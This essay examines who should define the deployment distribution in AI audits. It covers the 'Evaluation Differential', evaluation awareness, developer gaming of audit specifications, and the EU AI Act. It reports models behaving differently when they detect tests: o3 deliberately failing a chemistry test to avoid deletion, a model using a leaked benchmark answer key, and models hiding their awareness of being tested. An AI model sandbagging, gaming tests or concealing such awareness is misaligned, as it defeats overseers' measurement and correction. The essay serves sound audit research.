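# Who should define the deployment test distribution in AI audits

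## What a deployment distribution is and why an audit needs one

An AI audit is a check of an AI system against some claim about it, for instance that it seldom gives dangerous medical advice, or that it keeps one customer's data from another. Much of the evidence comes from tests that somebody runs before release. The claim is usually about what happens afterwards, when people use the system for purposes of their own. To get from the tests to the claim, an auditor needs a description of that later use: which tasks people bring, who they are, what instructions and tools the system has, and how often each combination comes up. That description is the deployment distribution. (The word "distribution" has its statistical sense here, a list of possibilities with a weight on each.)

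A retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The retailer has given the agent standing instructions and tools to look up orders, issue small refunds and hand chats over to staff. The developer, the company that built the model, ran the tests and usually holds the usage logs as well. The regulator has to judge whether the developer's claims are true, but usually sees only the test record. An independent auditor is an evaluator who is neither the developer nor the regulator, and whose pay and appointment do not depend on the result. The retailer also has a stake as a downstream institution, which did not build the model but knows its own customers.

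The developer's test suite might hold 500 scripted complaints, each with a tidy opening and a known right answer. Those complaints, with their settings and proportions, make up the test distribution. The deployment distribution represents the chats on the website. Since someone has to write it down, it helps to distinguish the declared distribution (what is on paper) from the realised one (what customers go on to do). The two can gradually diverge even if nobody lies.

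Whether an agent passes an audit can depend solely on the proportions of different cases in the deployment distribution. Suppose a retailer's agent grants forbidden refunds in 2% of ordinary chats and in 30% of chats where the customer threatens to post a bad review. If one customer in ten makes that threat, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If four in ten do, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%. With a limit of 10%, the same agent passes in the first case and fails in the second. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) therefore treat who has standing to define this distribution as the central governance question for such audits. They propose a specification that outsiders can contest.

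### What a specification has to fix

The specification is the document that defines the deployment distribution. It has to cover more than the model, because the same model behaves differently in different surroundings. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write this as B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and the context C (who the users are, what they want done, who oversees the work). They imagine two clinical systems that share a model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can tell these two systems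 apart.

For the retailer's agent, a specification would need at least the following.

| Item | What the specification would state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Order tracking, returns, refund disputes, complaints, questions that have nothing to do with the shop |
| Users | New and returning customers, their languages, angry customers, people attempting fraud |
| System prompt | The exact standing instructions, including the wording of the refund policy |
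| Tools | Order lookup, refunds and their ceiling, hand-over to staff, and what happens when a tool fails |
| Proportions | The share of each task, each kind of user and each combination that matters |
| Exclusions | Chats that the sample omits, such as those with attachments or from customers who withheld consent |
| Time window | The weeks that the sample stands for, with or without the December rush |

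An auditor who doesn't specify the prompt hasn't specified which agent is being audited, because small changes in wording can decide a score. In one customer-service test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, the policy in the prompt ruled out direct modifications, and the model found an indirect way to help the customer. The scoring rules counted only a flat refusal as correct, so the model failed. When Anthropic's testers reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification, the behaviour disappeared, according to passages from Anthropic reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5* by the blogger thezvi.

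Users' phrasing also matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It found a 24-percentage-point gap, on the institute's grading scale, between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. Auditors also can't correct for scaffolding with a standard adjustment, because the same scaffold can affect models differently. In a blinded comparison of 180 transcripts from three leading models under four scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that one set of instructions, meant to make the model help users check its answers, raised one model's score on that quality to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

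Exclusions and time windows are easy to overlook because they tend to be described in a methods section. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations through newer models to forecast misbehaviour. Their sample covers August 2025 to March 2026 and includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It omits temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, the coding product Codex, and everything that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface. They say that their estimates are most representative of this filtered set of conversations. A retailer's customer-service agent would typically run through a programming interface, so a distribution that is excellent for consumer ChatGPT could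 contain no such agents. They also found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt during those months complicate that comparison, but it still suggests that a sample from a quiet month can be a poor guide to a busy one.

An audit also needs a record of how the auditor applied the specification. The checklist from Vishwarupe and colleagues includes the model version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the excluded cases and the replay coverage. Replay coverage is the share of the original evaluation that the auditor reran with the same model under conditions that match real use. Replay is expensive, so Vishwarupe and colleagues expect most auditors to replay only a sample.

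### How well models tell tests from real use

Audits are harder because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not its output mentions the difference or its behavior changes. If models treated tests exactly like real requests, much of the above would matter less. A scripted refund complaint would still be a poor sample of complaints, but the auditor could at least trust the model's response to it.

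Williams and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They collected its transcripts from production (real use) and from traditional evaluations: coding benchmarks, question sets, and alignment tests, which probe for deception and similar misconduct. They then gave each transcript to the same model in a fresh session and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each category of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations. The cues were mostly crude, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms in production are understandable, since they came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

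A model's answer to a direct question shows what it can notice, which may be more than it notices unprompted. So the team also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test. These remarks appeared in 1.20% of samples from one group of alignment tests, 26.80% of samples from another, and 0.018% of production traffic.

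Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test but writes nothing about it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed any such awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often these remarks appear in safety tests and in deployment traffic, with the caveat that a lack of remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

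Anthropic tried to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, into readable sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions such as deleting important files. In real conversations, from users who had opted in to training, the figure was under 1%. The contrast between 26% and under 1% is more informative than either number alone. The descriptions can be wrong, and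 sometimes mention details that are not in the transcript, so Anthropic reads them for recurring themes and looks for corroboration elsewhere.

Researchers outside the developers find the same ability, in weaker form. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Smaller and open models also have the ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicates it across 37 open models and ties it more to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, than to size.

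To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers and auditors need examples of real use, and the result depends on which examples they pick. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their scores for real transcripts came from which company's model had written the replies. In clean data that share would be zero. All the models they asked were more likely to judge a conversation real if it was written by Claude than if it was written by a GPT or Gemini model. The researchers also say that their pool of transcripts, assembled from public sources, is unlikely to match any provider's true traffic. OpenAI found near-perfect separation between tests and use, using its own tests and traffic. The two teams also used different models and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither result shows how well a model could tell tests from a retailer's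 refund chats.

### Recognition and changed behaviour

None of this shows that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions and cites several findings of small effects. In one, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percent in compliance with requests when they inferred that they were being observed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real usage, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

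The clearest evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained models not to scheme, which in practice meant not taking covert actions. The models then took fewer covert actions in the tests, but they also became more aware of their situation. The training may have made them more honest, or it may have made them better at spotting the tests in which honesty counted. To separate these explanations, the researchers altered the models' chain of thought. Covert actions increased when they suppressed reasoning about the evaluation and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that awareness accounts for at least part of the measured improvement.

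That seems right, because the experimenters changed the model's awareness of being tested and saw its behaviour change as a result, whereas most other studies only observe the two together. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the behaviour would occur in real use. Even with that awareness removed, the test has a contrived scenario and a built-in temptation, and it differs from a refund chat in many other ways.

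Other interventions have had smaller effects, or effects in another direction. When Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier steering study in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model.

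The relation between a model's reasoning about being tested and its behavior can be messy. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the company's model o3 from late in its capability training through to release. They tracked metagaming, which they define as reasoning about graders and monitors outside the scenario's story. In a test where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions (in this case deliberate underperformance) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result may be a success, but the two researchers say they cannot yet distinguish a model that has learned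 to behave from one that has learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

So an auditor cannot assume that a system behaves better in tests than in deployment, or assume the size of any difference. Someone has to measure the difference for each agent and behaviour.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the thing to be measured a name and a definition. Choose a behaviour that a scorer can rate between 0 and 1, such as whether the agent grants a forbidden refund. Let P_T be the average score under the test distribution and P_D the average under the deployment distribution. The Evaluation Differential is

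ED = P_T − P_D.

For a bad behaviour, a negative value means that there is more of it in use than the tests revealed.

The full definition holds the task fixed. For one task x, say a request to refund a broken kettle, the auditor presents x in many test-like contexts c and in many contexts that resemble ordinary use. Writing p(x, c) for the expected score of the model's response, the differential for that task is

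ED_x = E[p(x, c) for c drawn from μ_T] − E[p(x, c) for c drawn from μ_D],

where E stands for the average. Averaging ED_x over a mix of tasks gives the figure for a whole test suite. Without the fixed task, a suite full of unusually hard complaints would produce a gap that had nothing to do with how the model treats tests. (In this notation μ_T and μ_D cover only the contexts, and a separate distribution covers the tasks. A specification of real use has to state both.) The scorer must also give the same response the same mark in either context, except where the context is part of what the scorer is rating. Otherwise a drifting grader would pass for a drifting model.

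To compare gaps across different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, plus a small constant to keep the division stable. They recommend reporting the raw difference as well, because a regulator can compare it with a limit. A model's ED can vary by behaviour. For example, an agent might grant forbidden refunds at the same rate in tests and in deployment but be ruder to real customers than to test scripts. The definition does not require that awareness of being tested cause the gap, so an auditor can establish a divergence without determining whether the model was aware.

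Testing in a wide variety of contexts and averaging the results does not avoid this problem, as a short proof shows. Suppose half the contexts are test-like and half are deployment-like, and consider two agents.

- Agent 1 shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones. Its average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and its ED is 1 − 0 = 1.
- Agent 2 shows the behaviour half the time in every context. Its average is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and its ED is ½ − ½ = 0.

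The averaged scores are identical, but the differentials are as far apart as 1 and 0. More runs will not reveal this difference, because they only estimate the average more precisely.

An average constrains the rate in use least at the midpoint of the scale, where the example sits, and more near the ends. If the equal-weight average rate of a bad behaviour is 5%, then P_T and P_D add up to 10%, so the rate in use cannot exceed 10%. But this assumes that half of the contexts really are deployment-like, which is the point in dispute. A conventional test suite uses only test-like contexts, so its score puts no upper limit on the rate in use.

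The consequence is sharpest where a rule sets a limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues work through a case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety claim is that it schemes in no more than 10% of real use. On the test record, the claim holds with room to spare. Now suppose that other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, because the model suppresses the behaviour when it recognises a test. Rearranging the definition gives

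P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is two and a half times the limit. In general, a claim that P_D stays at or below a limit τ fails whenever ED is less than P_T − τ. Here that is 5% − 10% = −5%, so a gap of anything more than five points in the wrong direction is enough to overturn the result.

The figure of −20 points is assumed to illustrate the arithmetic, and no published study has measured such a figure for real use. The nearest public example is the OpenAI and Apollo case. Vishwarupe and colleagues find the pattern there that would produce a reversal, but they cannot tell whether one occurred because the public report includes neither a usable limit nor a replay under deployment conditions.

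### Which claims need a deployment distribution

Many claims in an audit don't require a deployment distribution. Claims of the form "the system can do X" concern what is possible under the conditions observed, so one example is enough to establish them. If a tester gets the retailer's agent to reveal another customer's address, a single transcript shows that it can, regardless of how typical the conversation was or whether the model identified it as a test.

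A claim about how often something happens, or that its rate stays below a limit, has no meaning until someone specifies which uses are being counted. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had hypothesised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, then found the answer key and used it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the score still supports a claim about what the model can do under benchmark conditions. It does not support a claim about how often the model succeeds on ordinary research questions, because those don't come with an answer key for the model to find.

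This division partly follows the usual one between capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do. O'Brien describes a case in which a model's behavior did not reflect its ability. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. Passing a capability test proves the ability, but failing one may prove very little. A claim that a system *cannot* do something covers every context, including rare ones that a description of typical use would barely include.

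An audit can sometimes put an upper limit on how often a bad behaviour occurs, which is more informative than showing that it can occur but less informative than estimating its rate. If the test conditions provoke the behaviour more than ordinary use does, the rate in use will be lower than the rate under test, and the auditor doesn't need to know by how much. A suite made up entirely of customers who threaten and lie would give such a limit for forbidden refunds, provided that the agent does not behave better because the suite is obviously a test. That condition is hardest to meet for deception and other behaviours that a model can hold back when it recognises a test.

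Sometimes nobody can supply the distribution. The auditor may lack access to the model or money for enough queries, or the task may exist only as a test. For example, a scenario in which the refund agent discovers a plot to replace it has no ordinary counterpart on a shop's website. In such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would have the auditor label the claim undetermined, treat it as weakened, and state what further evidence would settle it. A regulator who holds only the test record would have to start by treating nearly every claim about a frequency or a limit this way.

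## How a developer who sees both records can shape the result

When nobody has described how an AI system is used in practice, a regulator will probably ask the developer to do it, because the developer usually has the logs. The developer can see both its test results and its usage data while writing the description, so it can work out beforehand which descriptions would let its system pass the audit.

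### What each party sees

| Party | Test results | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Everything, including unpublished runs | Its logs, within the limits of privacy rules and contracts |
| Developer of a model that anyone can download | Everything | Only the part that it hosts itself |
| Downstream institution, such as the retailer | What the developer publishes | Its own users, and how each case turned out |
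| Regulator | What the developer submits | Usually only public reports and the developer's summaries |

Developers do compare the two records. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against the rates that OpenAI measured in production after each model's release, which nobody outside the company could have done with the same data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is weaker evidence, because it compares safety tests with "deployment traffic" that comes from WildChat, a public dataset of chat conversations. Beam is the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so much of its use will happen on computers that Reflection cannot monitor.

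Outsiders see least when a company uses a model only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a product on the market leaves traces such as user complaints, press coverage and researchers' analyses, while an internal system leaves none. The internal version may also be a different system, since companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models launch training runs or change experimental code. Tests of the public version would then cover the wrong configuration as well as the wrong tasks. Because the developer is the only user, no retailer or hospital can contradict its account.

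The law requires developers to disclose little of this. As Kwon and Casper read the rules in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither provides for independent verification. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it requires detailed reports on general-purpose models only when they go on the market. AIREA, a bill in the US Congress, would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which companies to investigate.

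### The asymmetry argument

Vishwarupe and colleagues base their case on this imbalance. A regulator who sees only the test record can't tell whether a system behaves differently in use, and an audit should fix that by comparing testing with real use. But if the developer alone defines the deployment distribution, the regulator has only the developer's account of real use. The audit would then "authorise whatever the developer was already prepared to authorise". They also warn of a race to the bottom, presumably because a developer that describes its users candidly would look worse than a rival that doesn't.

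OpenAI sees both records for its consumer products, but a developer is much less likely to see both for downloadable models or a business customer's private traffic. A developer without the logs could still try to write a description that makes its model look good, but it would have to guess which one would.

Regulators usually see only the test record, but a public body can gather some deployment records itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a dataset of deployment trajectories, or records of models at work outside tests, which the researchers gathered to compare with their own test scenarios. With it they could examine whether a model recognised a test by the task or by the environment around it. Such a dataset shows what some real use looks like, but not how often each kind of use occurs among one developer's customers.

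Vishwarupe and colleagues cite no case of a developer slanting a deployment distribution. They were unlikely to find one, because their case studies rely on public reports and they list a first full audit with a leading developer as future work. They therefore show only that developers have an opportunity and a motive. How much that matters depends on how far a description can move a result, which can be calculated.

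### Proportions and exclusions

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, models a company that declares a mix of contexts, from which an auditor then draws the test cases. In his main setting the limit is a 5% failure rate and the auditor runs 400 trials. The system passes only if the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the rate is below the limit, which works out at 11 failures or fewer.

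Suppose that an assistant fails in 2% of chats and in 12% of agent tasks, where it carries out a series of actions with tools. Real use is 60% chat and 40% agent tasks, so the true failure rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%,

which is over the limit. If the developer declares 90% chat and 10% agent tasks, the rate under the declared mix is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of 11 or fewer failures in 400 trials.

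| Declared mix (chat / agent tasks) | Failure rate under that mix | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40, as in real use | 6% | 0.002 |
| 90 / 10 | 3% | 0.46 |
| 100 / 0 | 2% | 0.89 |

The system is the same in all three rows, and in each case its users would later see it fail 6% of the time.

deVadoss also proves a limit on how much a false mix can hide. The error in the failure rate is at most the distance between the two mixes (half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares) multiplied by the gap between the best and worst contexts. Here the distance is 0.3 and the gap is 10 percentage points, which gives 3 points, exactly the difference between 6% and 3%. If agent tasks failed only 3% of the time, the same false declaration would hide just 0.3 points. A regulator should therefore worry most about proportions when the failure rates in different contexts are far apart.

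A developer can get the proportions wrong without acting in bad faith. Chat might make up 90% of sessions but only 60% of tasks, and both are reasonable ways to count. An accurate description can also go out of date. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50%, so a description that was accurate at the start of that period would have been misleading by the end.

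Leaving out a whole category of use has a larger effect, as the last row of the table shows. If an auditor tests only chat, which is 60% of real use, the other 40% could always fail or never fail. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%, and more chat trials would not narrow that range. Developers often have good reasons for exclusions. OpenAI left out users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and disclosed it. But a developer could also exclude conversations with attachments because it had noticed that they go badly, and its methods section would read the same as if it had a good reason.

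Broad categories can hide a problem even when the developer excludes nothing. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. This system passes an audit of 400 trials with probability 0.85. To give the small group its own guarantee, an auditor sampling in proportion to use would need about 31,200 trials. A developer who reports only the total may never have checked that group separately.

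### Tools and harnesses

The scaffolding around a model in a test is often called a harness, and the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of tasks. For example, an agent might complete 65% of a set of long tasks with a plain harness that is the same for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that its developer built to help it keep track of its work.

Both scores could be genuine, but whoever writes the audit specification would have to decide which set-up represents real use. A customer who builds on the developer's harness may get a score closer to the second, and a customer with its own software may get one closer to the first. The developer could honestly defend either choice, even though the scores differ by 30 points.

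A developer may prefer a weaker harness when it claims that its model is too weak to be dangerous. Reflection ran the hacking tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* with the public version of its own harness, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity. Reflection acknowledges that the score depends on the harness as much as on the model and that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. It argues that this would not change its overall conclusion, because the model did much worse on hard challenges than on medium ones. That may be right, but an outside auditor would want to try a better harness before agreeing.

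Changing the set-up after the test is harder to do innocently. A company could test the refund agent with a strict system prompt and then release it with a looser one. But a routine update by a team unaware of the audit could have the same effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask auditors to record the model version, tools and configuration partly to catch such silent updates and hidden changes.

### Tuning to the specification and rewording the claim

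Once a developer knows the specification, it can train the system to do well specifically on the cases it covers, much as a carmaker can tune an engine to a published emissions test. Singh and colleagues tested something similar by training models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and scoring them on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's prompts. When the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the gains on other tasks were limited.

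Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about a leaderboard with new questions and human voters. That is a fair criticism of the claim about the leaderboard. But a published audit specification may be more like ArenaHard than like the live leaderboard, because it is also fixed.

Developers may tune a system to the specification without intending to deceive anyone, since they normally use data from real use to improve their products. If the specification matches real use, training on it should help real users too. But if the specification leaves out some cases, the system can improve on the listed ones without improving on the rest.

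Rewording the claim can have the same effect as changing the distribution. A developer whose assistant can't meet "fails in fewer than 5% of uses" might switch to a true claim, "fails in fewer than 5% of chats". It could also count failures per step instead of per task. If each agent task takes 40 steps and each failed task contains one bad step, a 12% failure rate per task becomes 0.3% per step.

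Vishwarupe and colleagues call this restricted-claim shopping. It is hard to police because their audit method narrows claims to what the evidence supports, so a developer who narrows a claim honestly and one who does it for convenience can end up with the same wording. They propose printing the original and final claims side by side. This helps a careful reader, but they acknowledge the reader still has to notice how much weaker the final claim is.

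### Selective reporting and the Chatbot Arena dispute

A developer can also run several tests and report only the best one. In the example, this rarely works with the true mix, because each attempt has a 0.002 chance of passing and even 20 attempts would produce a pass only about 4% of the time. With the 90/10 mix, three attempts give an 84% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.54³). A developer who slants the mix moderately therefore has a good chance of passing by repeating the test a few times and not reporting the failures.

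Repeated testing can be proper, for instance when a system returns for approval after an update, but false passes still accumulate. deVadoss simulated 24 successive audits of systems that were acceptable 70% of the time and exactly at the limit otherwise. With a fresh test at the same standard each time, 23% of the sequences contained at least one false pass.

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested several private variants of a model under anonymous names and then chose which to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

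If chance affects every score, the best of several scores will on average be too high. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the baseline.

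Arena replied that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company benefits from noise when it can keep the higher score and discard the lower. If the margins are 95% intervals of roughly 20 points either way, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

Arena had a better objection to the simulation, whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated that choosing among 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This seems right for Arena's own users. But the chosen variant is the best on Arena's mix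 of prompts, and new votes on the same mix can't show whether it is also the best for a retailer.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. The rules later changed somewhat. Under the September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (LMArena is an earlier name for Arena), scores from pre-release testing stay preliminary until enough new votes come in after release, and retired models are listed publicly. Companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently, but the policy doesn't require that or disclosure of the number of variants.

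### When a regulator can correct for selection

A regulator who expects a developer to pick its best results can sometimes correct for that selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the highest results from a large pool can be more or less informative to a decision maker than the same number of random results, depending on the shape of the noise.

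Suppose a score is the system's true quality plus noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The better of two scores is too high by 0.56 on average, but its variance is only 0.68, compared with 1 for a single score, because the best results tend to be close together. A regulator who subtracts 0.56 therefore gets a more precise estimate than one random score would give. If the noise has a longer upper tail, selection can make the estimate less precise, even after the correction. With exponential noise, for example, the better of two scores has 1.25 times the variance of a single one.

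Both corrections require the regulator to know how many results the developer chose from. With bell-curve noise, the best of 27 scores is too high by about 2 standard deviations on average. A regulator who thinks it is the only score will make no correction. This is a good reason to require developers to disclose how many tests they ran, even if they keep the individual results private.

In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a different problem, where someone can secretly falsify the test's inputs at a cost. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. It also gives applicants who miss the regulator's standard some chance of approval, so that falsifying enough to reach the stricter one isn't worthwhile for them. Applicants who meet the regulator's standard may have to falsify a little to reach the stricter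 one, and the design relies on this falsification.

In an audit, this might mean requiring a declared failure rate of 3% when the regulator would accept 5%. This hurts an honest developer with a 4% failure rate, which is good enough for the regulator but fails the audit unless it distorts its description of its traffic. The approach also works only if falsification is difficult. Changing 60/40 to 90/10 in a document takes almost no effort, which is why deVadoss would fine companies for declaring a mix that their real traffic doesn't match.

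A simpler remedy for slanted proportions is to ask for separate results for each context. If the developer reports 2% for chat and 12% for agent tasks, anyone can calculate the overall rate for a different mix. The regulator then only needs to know whether agent tasks make up more than 30% of use, because above that share the overall rate passes 5%.

The declared mix still affects how reliable this correction is. Of 400 trials at 90/10, only 40 are agent tasks, so the standard error on their 12% failure rate is about 5 percentage points. Reweighting to the true mix gives an estimate of 6% with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the rate is above 5%. Sampling at 60/40 would have reduced the standard error to about 1.2 points. The regulator can fix this by requiring a minimum number of trials in each context. If the developer left out agent tasks altogether,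 reweighting cannot correct the result because there is no agent failure rate to use.

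## The case for letting the developer define it

The main reason to let the developer write the specification is that often only the developer can count how common each use is. A regulator could use those counts to correct a slanted mix. The developer also knows which system prompt and tools are live, which safety filters surround the model and which features will arrive next month. Anyone else would have to ask it for most of this. The developer's logs contain uses that nobody would think to put in a test. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

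Privacy is another reason to let the developer define the distribution. The logs are people's conversations, some of them about illness, debt or trouble at work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that labs usually cannot share them with outside researchers. A developer can strip out names, run the analysis on its own computers and publish only totals. Handing the logs to an agency or an auditor would create a second place from which they could leak.

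Developers can also update a specification quickly. Williams and colleagues suspect that their forecasts would have been better if they had used only the latest conversations instead of a longer window. A developer can draw a new sample every week, but an agency can't if it has to consult the public before each change.

Finally, the developer makes the claim about its system and should answer for it. If an agency wrote the distribution and the system then failed in a use the agency had overlooked, the developer could reply that it had passed the official test, an excuse it would not have if it had chosen the distribution itself.

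OpenAI's researchers make several of these points, but they don't ask for sole control and they encourage outside audits based on public data. The law favours the developer more than they do.

### Where the law already gives developers this role

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the "provider", and it decides the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider describes the setting and conditions of that use in its instructions and technical documentation. Its "promotional or sales materials" count too, so it can't describe a narrow use in its paperwork and advertise a wider one.

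The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review. Some recruiters will predictably reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications, so the company must evaluate that risk. The provider makes the first judgement about what is foreseeable, but the standard is objective.

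Testing of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, must ensure that they "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Providers must test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance to suit that purpose. The test data must be "sufficiently representative" and reflect the places, people and conditions for which the provider intends the system. All these duties refer to a purpose the provider wrote. None explicitly requires the provider to state how common each use is, although those proportions can decide whether a system passes.

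For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also does the final check, under an "internal control" procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (an outside certifier). Some biometric systems do need one. After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

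The Act assigns duties based on a system's intended purpose, so they can fall on a company that did not build the model. A retailer that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool would become the provider of that tool. The law therefore supports letting the developer define the test distribution more strongly for a finished product than for a model that thousands of firms adapt.

General-purpose models have separate rules, because they have no single intended purpose. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details for developers who choose to sign it. They agree to test with scaffolding and tools that "match the expected use context", judged partly by the products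 into which they plan to build the model. They also agree to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to their own testers. A developer can do without these evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. Outsiders may therefore run some of the tests, but much of the information about expected use still comes from the developer. (The European Commission can also evaluate these models itself.)

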